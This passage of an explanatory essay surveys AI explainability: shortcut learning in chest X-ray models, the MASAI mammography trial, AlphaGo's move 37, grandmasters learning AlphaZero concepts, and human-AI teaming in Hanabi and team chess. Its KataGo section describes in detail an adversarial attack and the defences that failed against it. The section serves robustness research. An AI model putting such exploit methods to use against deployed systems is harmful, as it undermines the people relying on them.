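Researchers also use heat maps to look for faults across many images. This helped expose two well-known cases of shortcut learning in medicine. Both involved research models from 2018 and the early COVID-19 pandemic, not the screening products now in use.

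In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on about 158,000 X-rays from three US hospital systems. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than one without (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A model trained on images from two of the systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), scored 0.931 on new images from those two but 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana.

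The likely reason was that about 34% of the training images from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A model that could recognise the hospital could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well without looking at the lungs. Just ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would score 0.861.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether a network could recognise the hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images. Heat maps highlighted features such as the metal markers that technicians place on or beside the patient to show left and right. The researchers also changed the mix of training images to make the difference in pneumonia rates larger or smaller. A larger difference raised the score on new images from the training hospitals but did not improve it on images from Indiana.

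DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same problem in models for detecting COVID-19. Many developers had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so a model could use any difference between the collections to get the right answer. The models were almost perfect on images from the same collections that had been kept out of training, but much worse on images from other hospitals. Heat maps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image. A second network, trained to alter negative images until the model classified them as positive, changed some of the same features.

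Accuracy on held-out images had not revealed any of this because those images came from the same hospitals and carried the same markers, with the same link to disease, so the shortcut worked as well as it had in training. Testing at a new hospital exposed the fault, but that doesn't always work. If both hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a model that has learned to recognise portable scanners would perform well at both.

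This kind of shortcut was much less likely to work in MASAI. Every woman in the trial was scanned on the same make of machine, so recognising the scanner could not have helped the AI pick out those with cancer. Its scores still separated high-risk from low-risk women very well. They may depend partly on something incidental to cancer, but it would have to vary among women screened in the same programme.

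Developers and health services now put more weight on tests in actual use. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings when the Danish programme introduced AI. A German study of more than 460,000 women found detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of the gains. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that some clinics in Hungary and the United States also use AI, and that many Swedish regions have started to introduce it since MASAI. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites that is testing AI as a replacement for the second reader. Because the trial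 covers so many sites, it should provide much more evidence on whether performance carries over from one hospital to another.

### Is proven reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should ask for evidence of accuracy before they ask for explanations. The argument has four steps:

1. Doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain.
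2. Theories about how treatments work are often wrong, and some treatments that made sense in theory turned out to be useless or harmful.
3. Careful testing can show that something works even if nobody knows how.
4. Doctors should therefore accept an unexplained system for a particular task once tests have shown that it does that task reliably, especially if an explainable system would be less accurate.

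MASAI is a good example of the kind of evidence London has in mind. US clinics had no such evidence when they widely adopted computer-aided detection, an older technology that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. There was a plausible account of how it would help, but Pesapane notes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

The chest X-ray models do not refute London either, because nobody had shown that they were reliable at new hospitals. London would limit each system to the uses in which testers have validated it. This is harder than the comparison with drugs suggests, because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while an imaging model receives different inputs from different scanners and its makers keep updating it. Lång and colleagues are storing the trial's mammograms so they can rerun them through newer versions. This will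 show how the scores have changed, but not how radiologists would have responded to the new scores.

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Formanek give a more general account of when to trust unexplained software, called *computational reliabilism*. They argue that people are justified in believing a program's result if the process behind it usually gives correct results. They propose four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable: checks of the program against its design and against reality, tests of whether its results hold up when conditions change, its history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. The chest X-ray models did well on familiar data but failed on data from a different hospital. The MASAI trial provides strong evidence for Transpara from real use, but it could not test Transpara on other scanners.

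Durán and Jongsma add in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that a reliable result does not settle what a doctor should do. The MASAI radiologists had to decide whether each woman needed more tests, and they often overruled the software. They could do this without knowing how it reached its result because they could examine the same image themselves. Examining the image helps less when the software has detected a sign of cancer that a radiologist can't see.

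*The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods of explaining a model's output cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map over part of a lung doesn't show whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant, so doctors tend to assume that it responded to what they would have looked for. The explanation can also be wrong, and doctors have no easy way to tell. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough testing as the main safeguard, but accept that explanations can help developers find faults. The weak results for heat maps in experiments with clinicians support this position, as does researchers' use of heat maps to investigate the chest X-ray models.

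### The case for models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, but draws a different conclusion. *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) argues as follows:

1. A separate explanation of an unreadable model cannot match it in every case. If it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model.
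2. The explanation is therefore sometimes wrong, and users can't tell when.
3. People can check the actual reasoning of a model that is readable by design, and so find mistakes that test scores hide.
4. Readable models are often just as accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure.
5. For important decisions, developers should therefore use a readable model unless they can show that none is accurate enough.

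*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a mistake that reading a model can reveal. Models trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records, but only because doctors had treated those patients as high-risk and given them intensive care. Using the models to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous. Testing them on held-out records would have missed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern, but a doctor who read the rule could see it at once.

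If the chest X-ray model had been readable, and radiologists could see that it was using a metal marker to diagnose pneumonia, they might have noticed the shortcut just as quickly. But some shortcuts are harder to recognise. A model could use a faint texture produced by one type of scanner, and a radiologist might mistake that texture for a property of the tissue.

The claim that readable models are just as accurate is harder to defend for mammograms, which consist of millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. Rudin and colleagues built a model that judges a breast lump by comparing the lump's edges with known examples, and in their tests it was about as accurate as unreadable models. However, it judged lumps that radiologists had already located, which is easier than screening a whole mammogram. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026) reviewed 14 studies, including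 six on models designed to be readable. Few of the 14 tested their systems on data from elsewhere or with radiologists.

For screening like that in MASAI, the evidence favours London's argument. No readable model has been through a comparable trial, so rejecting Transpara for lack of an explanation would mean giving up a tested system for an untested one. Rudin's argument is stronger for a hospital with different scanners or a newer version of the software, where the trial's results may not apply. Staff there could run the software on their own past scans, but it would take years to collect enough interval cancers to check what it misses. With a readable model, they could see sooner if it was relying on the wrong features.

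## Go and chess: winning moves that people did not understand

A game of Go or chess ends within hours in a result that nobody disputes, so a program that plays these games is much easier to score than one that reads mammograms. The best programs have beaten the best humans for years. But people could not tell from the wins alone why the moves worked, or that the Go programs had a weakness that a person could learn to exploit.

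### Move 37

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They score points by surrounding territory and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, which presses an opponent's stone towards the edge of the board from a point diagonally next to it. Players usually do this to stones on the third line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it to one on the fourth, which offered Lee a wider strip of territory along the side in exchange for influence in the centre. A player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said the move went "against all conventional teaching".

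Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, records that AlphaGo's creative moves surprised the expert commentators. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who was advising the AlphaGo team, did not understand move 37 at first, but within about ten seconds saw how it fitted the rest of the game. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply, according to Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* He lost and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *the human dethroning continues*, said afterwards that he had never felt ahead.

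AlphaGo's 4–1 match win is good evidence that it was the stronger player, but weaker evidence that move 37 was good. A game of Go often lasts more than 200 moves, and a strong player can win despite a few poor ones.

### How a program chooses its moves

AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022). It could make this estimate because it had trained on human games before it improved by playing against itself. It played the move anyway because it chose by searching through possible continuations, not by what a human would do.

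Later programs use a simpler version of the same search. One of them is KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, studied it. For any position, its neural network gives each legal move a probability, which is a first guess at how promising the move is. It also estimates the chance of winning from that position. The program then builds a tree of possible games:

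1. It starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network estimates the chance of winning from there.
3. The program adds this estimate to the running average for every move on the path.
4. It repeats these steps, often thousands of times, and then usually plays the move it has tried most often.

At each branch in step 1, the program follows the move with the highest value of

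Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average estimate so far, P is the network's first guess, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the program has tried the move, and c is a constant. The formula favours moves that have done well but gives a bonus to moves the program has hardly tried.

Suppose c is 1 and the program has visited a position 400 times. It has tried an obvious move 300 times, with a first guess of 60% and an average of 0.50, so that move scores 0.54. It has tried an odd-looking move only nine times, with a first guess of 5% and an average of 0.52. The odd move scores 0.62, so the program tries it next. If its average stays high, it will eventually overtake the obvious one.

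During training, the network learns to predict both the move the search will choose and the winner of the game. Better predictions make the search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from. This process does not require the program to have a reason for a move that a person would recognise, such as "this stone is too weak to attack".

The program's full reason for choosing a move is that thousands of estimates averaged higher for that move than for the others. The program can also print the predicted continuation, which a strong player can often follow. This continuation accurately shows part of the search, but it does not explain why the network rates the final position highly.

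Even the developers may be unable to explain a result. Lee won the fourth game after a move that AlphaGo had also given a one-in-10,000 chance of being played. In an interview with the University of Toronto, a researcher on the project said it was difficult to tell exactly which weakness had led to AlphaGo's loss.

Some of what these networks learn does match human ideas. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close matches between its internal calculations and human chess concepts.

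### An attack that beat superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, specifically to beat KataGo. The attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it.

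The first attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a hand-written rule limiting when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

They trained another attacker against the corrected program, and this one won by capturing stones. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then gradually surrounds the group and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often it detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group.

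The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker itself loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, because it was learning to exploit one opponent rather than to play well.

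People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since beaten several other top programs in the same way.

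### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions where the attack was already under way as the starting point for a small share of its training games. The updated program learned to beat the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one defence, KataGo went through nine rounds of training, each against a newly improved attacker. The table gives results from both studies.

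| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |

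The gift attack, which was new, led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. Training the new attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with one that can relate distant points directly. This should have helped if the problem was that the old design could not detect a large ring, but ring attacks also beat the new network. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that training by self-play causes the weakness.

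The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched a lot. But with each defence, the program mainly learned to handle the rings it had seen. A person who understands the trick can defend against the variations about equally easily and can explain the defence to a beginner.

### Why so many wins did not reveal it

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had practised against it and used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness.

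Self-play is good at exposing mistakes that the program can punish. But when KataGo plays itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so neither has a reason to build or attack one. Strong human opponents did not find the weakness either, because they were trying to play well and the attack depends on moves that would lose to a competent player. KataGo could therefore win any number of ordinary games without facing a serious ring attack.

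A long run of wins is evidence that a program will rarely lose to opponents like those it has already beaten, but not that it will rarely lose to different ones. An attacker can deliberately create a distribution shift by steering almost every game towards a position that would otherwise hardly ever arise. Hurricane forecasters do not have this problem, because nobody can control the weather to make their models fail.

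The flaw still showed up in the results once researchers had trained the right opponent, so they could find it without explaining how the network worked. Wang and colleagues later looked inside KataGo and found that a few parts of one layer reacted very differently to a ring than to an almost identical shape with a gap. That gives researchers a place to look, but it does not yet explain the mistake.

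### What Go players learned

Lee said after the match that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Many players began to study with similar programs once these became available. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 to see how play changed.

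They scored each move with KataGo:

decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the human's move), in percentage points

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. Average move quality changed little over the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee, then rose sharply. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) cites a separate study in which the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved more.

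Shin and colleagues also found the point at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the database. After superhuman AI appeared, these departures came earlier in the game, and the moves that made them got better. Such a move had scored about 0.61 points worse than other moves on average, but afterwards it was still worse by only about 0.09 points.

Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

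- About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves also rose.
- Quality rose for moves 21 to 50 as well, although by move 21 about 99% of games had already reached a new sequence that nobody could have memorised.
- Players also responded better just after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line.
- Adding 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the earlier records barely changed the rise in novelty, so most of the new human sequences were not copies of those games.

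Memorisation probably explains some of the improvement, but these results make it unlikely to explain all of it.

*Computers and chess masters* reports that Korean players who had no access to the new programs while serving in the army did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is better evidence that AI caused the change in play after 2016 than a before-and-after comparison, which cannot show the cause by itself.

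Using KataGo to judge players who learned from similar programs is also somewhat circular, since a blind spot it shares with them would count as good play. But KataGo still rates ordinary positions far better than any human does, so this is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

The new ideas were mostly variations within familiar opening styles. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) studied the first few moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level and no major new family of openings appeared. Players in the early 20th century had changed their openings far more.

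This is compatible with the findings of Shin and colleagues, who studied games up to move 60. Players could keep the same first two moves and still reach a new position a few moves later.

After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) adds that a version trained without any human games later won 89 games to 11 against the version that had beaten Ke. But Beheim points out that self-taught programs arrived at many of the openings that humans already used. People had found good openings over centuries of play, though the programs were much better at the moves that followed.

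### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players studied the programs' moves and worked out the ideas for themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero's network and teach them to chess grandmasters.

They looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned only near the end of its training. The method then had four steps:

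1. **Find a candidate.** In each position, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with others that it rejected. At every step of a continuation, one layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers searched for another list, v, that scores the chosen continuation at least as high as the rejected ones throughout:

   minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z(chosen, t) ≥ v·z(rejected, t) at every step t

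Here v·z means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the total size of the numbers in v, keeps the concept simple by setting most of them to zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.
2. **Check that it can be taught.** The researchers found other positions that fit v and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves there. They kept the concept if this training improved its results on positions it had not seen, and by more than training on random positions did. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
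3. **Check that it is new.** They tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct v more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.
4. **Turn it into puzzles.** They selected positions that illustrated each concept, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

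In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king more exposed, which gives the seemingly pointless detour a purpose. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally considered a bad trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

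All four grandmasters improved:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their overall score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. One of the harder concepts involved giving up material for more space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles for this concept, but later rejected the correct move in another because Black seemed able to keep the extra material.

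The results are encouraging but cannot show exactly what the grandmasters learned. The study had no comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles, so some of the gain could come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and nobody tested whether the grandmasters later played better in real games.

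Even the researchers' descriptions of the concepts are tentative. The grandmasters may have learned to recognise when an idea applies without being able to state it, much as people often learn chess from examples. This helps them play better, but it would not be enough for someone who needed to check AlphaZero's reasoning.

Some of AlphaZero's moves may also be poor advice for humans. It learned against an opponent as strong as itself, and its training didn't reward it for winning quickly or keeping the position simple. Grandmasters often choose a slightly weaker move that leaves fewer chances to go wrong, which can be sensible because they have to play the rest of the game themselves.

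## Hanabi and team chess: AI as a partner

When an AI is a partner, a person has to respond to its moves, so even an excellent move can do harm if the person doesn't understand it. Researchers have studied this problem in the card game Hanabi and in team versions of chess. These games have a clear score, and human players can also report what their partner was like to work with.

### One hint, two meanings

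In two-player Hanabi, the players work together to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The score is the sum of the top cards, so the maximum is 25. Each player holds five cards and can see the partner's hand but not their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit on a pile
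- discard a card, which earns back a hint token
- spend one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number

Hanabi players may communicate only through hints. Hints are too scarce to describe every card in full, so good players read more into a hint than its literal meaning. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a common human convention in which a hint about a newly drawn card means "play it now".

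Suppose the red pile has reached 2, and the AI has just drawn the red 3, its only red card. The person sees this and hints "red". By the human convention, the AI should play the card and earn a point. But Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, an earlier study from the same group, that some AI agents use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". Such an agent would keep the red 3 and discard its fifth card. If that card was the only blue 5, nobody can finish the blue pile and the best possible score drops to 24. One player in the 2021 study said of an AI partner, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

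The same hint can also be misread the other way. If the AI says "red" to get the person to discard the red card, the person may play it instead and lose a life. This happens because the two players are following different conventions, though both conventions are sensible.

Self-play produces private conventions like this because any code works if both players use it, and a copy of the agent always does. Nothing in the training favours the codes that people use. The resulting agents can be nearly perfect with a copy and hopeless with anyone else, as these average scores from the 2021 study's survey of earlier work show:

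| Agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar AI agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not tested |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The extra task was to predict whether each card was playable, safe to discard or unknown. The scores come from experiments with different conditions, so small differences between them mean little, but those conditions can't explain a fall as large as 24.0 to 3.0. A developer who tested SAD only with copies of itself would not have seen the problem.

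### Training for an unknown partner

Other-Play, the method behind the last row, tries to prevent private conventions by removing arbitrary choices. Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with the example of two strangers who must each choose one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies trained together will settle on one of the nine, but a stranger could not know which. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11 points. The lever worth 0.9 is the better choice because it is the only one that stands out.

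Other-Play finds such choices by relabelling the game during training. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so the agent plays with a copy of itself for which the colours have been shuffled. If π is the agent's way of playing and φ is a random shuffle, training looks for the π that maximises

average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

where J is the expected score of the two partners. A code such as "red means play and blue means discard" fails this test, because the partner may have red and blue swapped. But "any colour hint means discard your fifth card" treats all colours alike, so shuffling them does not disrupt it. This is why Other-Play can still produce conventions that would baffle a person.

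Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes how the agent interprets its partner's moves. At the first level, the agent treats the partner's past moves as if they had been chosen at random, so a red hint shows it only which cards are red. It learns the best way to play on that basis, so it cannot develop a private code. At the second level, it assumes that its partner plays like a first-level agent, so it can also infer why a sensible partner would give that hint now. Each further level assumes a partner from the level below.

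Agents trained this way base their habits on the rules of the game instead of on chance events in training, so their habits tend to be compatible. In the 2025 study, fourth-level agents averaged 24.2 when paired with a copy of themselves and 23.9 when paired with an agent from a separate training run.

### What people thought of their partners

In the 2021 study, 29 adults played three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Nobody told them which partner was which. Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it, since its designers had built it to play with unfamiliar partners.

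The scores did not differ significantly between the two, though with only 29 players the study could have missed a small difference. But the players clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better and considered it the better player.

The 19 most experienced Hanabi players rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts save effort by recognising familiar situations, which they can't do when a partner keeps producing unfamiliar ones. Some players reported that Other-Play took little mental effort, but only because they had given up on working with it.

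Giving up on an AI partner matters even when it doesn't show in the score. Players in an experiment have to finish their games, but a doctor or pilot who finds a system baffling may stop using it.

The 2025 study was much larger, with 241 people and eight agents, including one that moved at random. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated each agent on statements such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing". Six of the answers made up a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about winning.

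The team's score was still only a weak guide to the rating. The correlation was 0.35, meaning that the score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Without the random agent, which almost everyone disliked, the correlation fell to 0.20 and the share to about 4%. An agent's score with a copy of itself predicted the rating slightly better than the team's score did when the random agent was included. Its score with unrelated AI agents did not predict the rating at all once the random agent was excluded. Other-Play and a similar agent, Any-Play, did best with unrelated agents, but people rated them low.

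Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above the rule-based programs, and scored higher with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did. The larger study suggests that people dislike partners with habits they can't follow, whereas the 2021 result had raised the possibility that they simply dislike partners that learn for themselves. An agent can learn without human examples and still be a popular partner if its training discourages private codes.

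The 2025 paper is less clear on whether the original comparison held up. Siu and colleagues describe the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play as comparable, but elsewhere they put Other-Play well below most of the other agents. The off-belief agents were also among the strongest players in the study, so people may have liked them partly for their skill as well as for their clear style.

### Moves that look like blunders

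Some moves in Hanabi look wrong to anyone, such as discarding a card that earlier hints have shown could be played, or playing a card that they have shown won't fit. The partner can see the AI's hand and remembers the hints, so these moves suggest that the AI either wasn't paying attention or doesn't understand the game.

In the 2025 study, an agent's teamwork rating was lower by about nine points, or 26% of the scale, for each additional percentage point of its moves that discarded a card known to be playable. But this figure is an extrapolation, because every agent except the random one made such discards in at most 0.5% of its moves. The agents also differed in many other ways that could have affected their ratings.

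The study's more direct evidence comes from a button that players could press whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. When they pressed it after the AI played a card, the card was already known not to fit 43% of the time. When they pressed it after a discard, the AI had thrown away a card known to be playable 13% of the time. Players therefore noticed these moves, although most of the discards they questioned were of other kinds.

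A good move can look like a blunder. Siu and colleagues mention AlphaGo's move 37, where the confusion did no harm because only an opponent had to respond to it. A Hanabi partner who sees such a move may start to ignore the AI's hints, which could lose more than the move gained. Siu and colleagues therefore suggest training agents to avoid moves that look irrational, or explaining such moves to the partner in advance. Under the first option, the agent would sometimes give up a better move to keep its partner cooperating.

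### Measuring what makes a good partner

Teamwork is a vague concept, and most studies have measured it with their own questions. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two standard questionnaires. One covers how cooperative the AI partner seemed, including whether it made its aims clear, behaved predictably and responded to guidance. The other covers whether the person felt that they and the AI were a team.

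In one study, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based agent and with a learned agent. On the first questionnaire, which used a scale from 1 to 6, the average ratings were 4.1 for people, 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 2.4 for the learned agent. On the question closest to predictability, the rule-based agent and human partners both averaged 3.7, while the learned agent averaged 2.3.

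Before filling in the questionnaires, the students found out whether their partner had been human, which could explain the small gap in ratings between people and the rule-based agent. It is less likely to explain the much larger gap between the two artificial agents. However, the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, a method known to produce agents that play badly with anyone else. Its low rating therefore doesn't contradict the good results for off-belief learning.

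Students rated their own contribution about the same whichever of the three partners they played with, at 4.5 to 4.7. They apparently didn't blame themselves when the teamwork was poor. This could make it harder for people to adapt to an AI partner, since they may see no need to change what they do.

Attig and colleagues also tried the questionnaires on 182 people who checked facts in encyclopedia articles with a chatbot based on GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller language model. One version of the chatbot corrected errors, a second also added sources, a third corrected errors but simplified the text without being asked, and a fourth did not help with the errors. The answers were consistent enough to suggest that the questionnaires work for chatbots as well as for card games. But both questionnaires measure users' impressions, and the researchers have not yet tested whether high ratings go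 with better work.

### Chess with a weaker partner

People's ratings can suggest that an AI is hard to work with, but a more direct test is whether a weaker partner can carry on from where the AI leaves off. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran this test in chess in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). Their strong player was a small version of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Their weak player was Maia, a program trained to imitate human players. The version they used imitated people who were stronger than only about a fifth of players on the website Lichess.

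The team chess experiments used two kinds of game. In the tag-team version, each side has a strong and a weak player who cannot consult each other, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them makes it. In "hand and brain", a version that grandmasters also play, the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player decides which knight to move and where.

In both versions, the best move in ordinary chess may be the wrong one. Suppose an attack gives the team a 70% chance of winning if the strong player makes its next move, but only 40% if the weak player does. A quieter move gives 62% with the strong player and 58% with the weak one. If a fair coin decides who moves next, the attack gives an average chance of 55% and the quieter move 60%.

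Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of agent to make such choices:

- The *tree* agent adds a search of possible continuations to Maia, so it looks ahead by imagining moves that a weak player would make.
- The *expector* agent uses models of the other players. In the tag-team game it considers who might make each of the next two moves, which gives four equally likely combinations, and chooses the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.
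- The *attuned* agent is a version of Leela with further training in games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Each agent then teamed up with Maia against Leela and another copy of Maia. All three won more than half the available points in both games. The best results were 66.5% for the expector agent in the tag-team game and about 60% for the tree agent in hand and brain.

The new agents were weaker than Leela in ordinary chess, where the expector agent scored 14% against it and the tree agent 0.5%. Teams that used Maia for both roles did poorly, so being weak in the same way as the partner was not enough.

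The researchers found the source of the advantage by measuring how much each move lowered the team's chance of winning. In the tag-team game, the expector agent's moves lowered it by an average of 0.21 percentage points more than Leela's did, but its weak partner's moves lowered it by 0.84 points less than those of Leela's weak partner. The net advantage was 0.63 points, and small advantages add up over a whole game.

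The agents' higher win rates came partly from helping their partner and partly from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. In hand and brain, the tree agent's choices made its own partner's moves slightly worse, but it made up for this by drawing more mistakes from the opponents. Only the help would carry over to work without an opponent, such as writing software with a colleague, so the win rates overstate how much better these agents would be as partners in that kind of work.

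The weak partners were also programs. To get closer to real players, Hamade and colleagues tested the expector agent with 23 versions of Maia, each trained to imitate a particular person. The agent used only a general model of players at that level. Its median score fell to 53.3%, but it still had a significant advantage with 18 of the 23. When the weak partner was instead a conventional chess program limited to the same strength, agents designed for Maia lost. They had adapted to human-like mistakes, which differ from those of a weakened computer.

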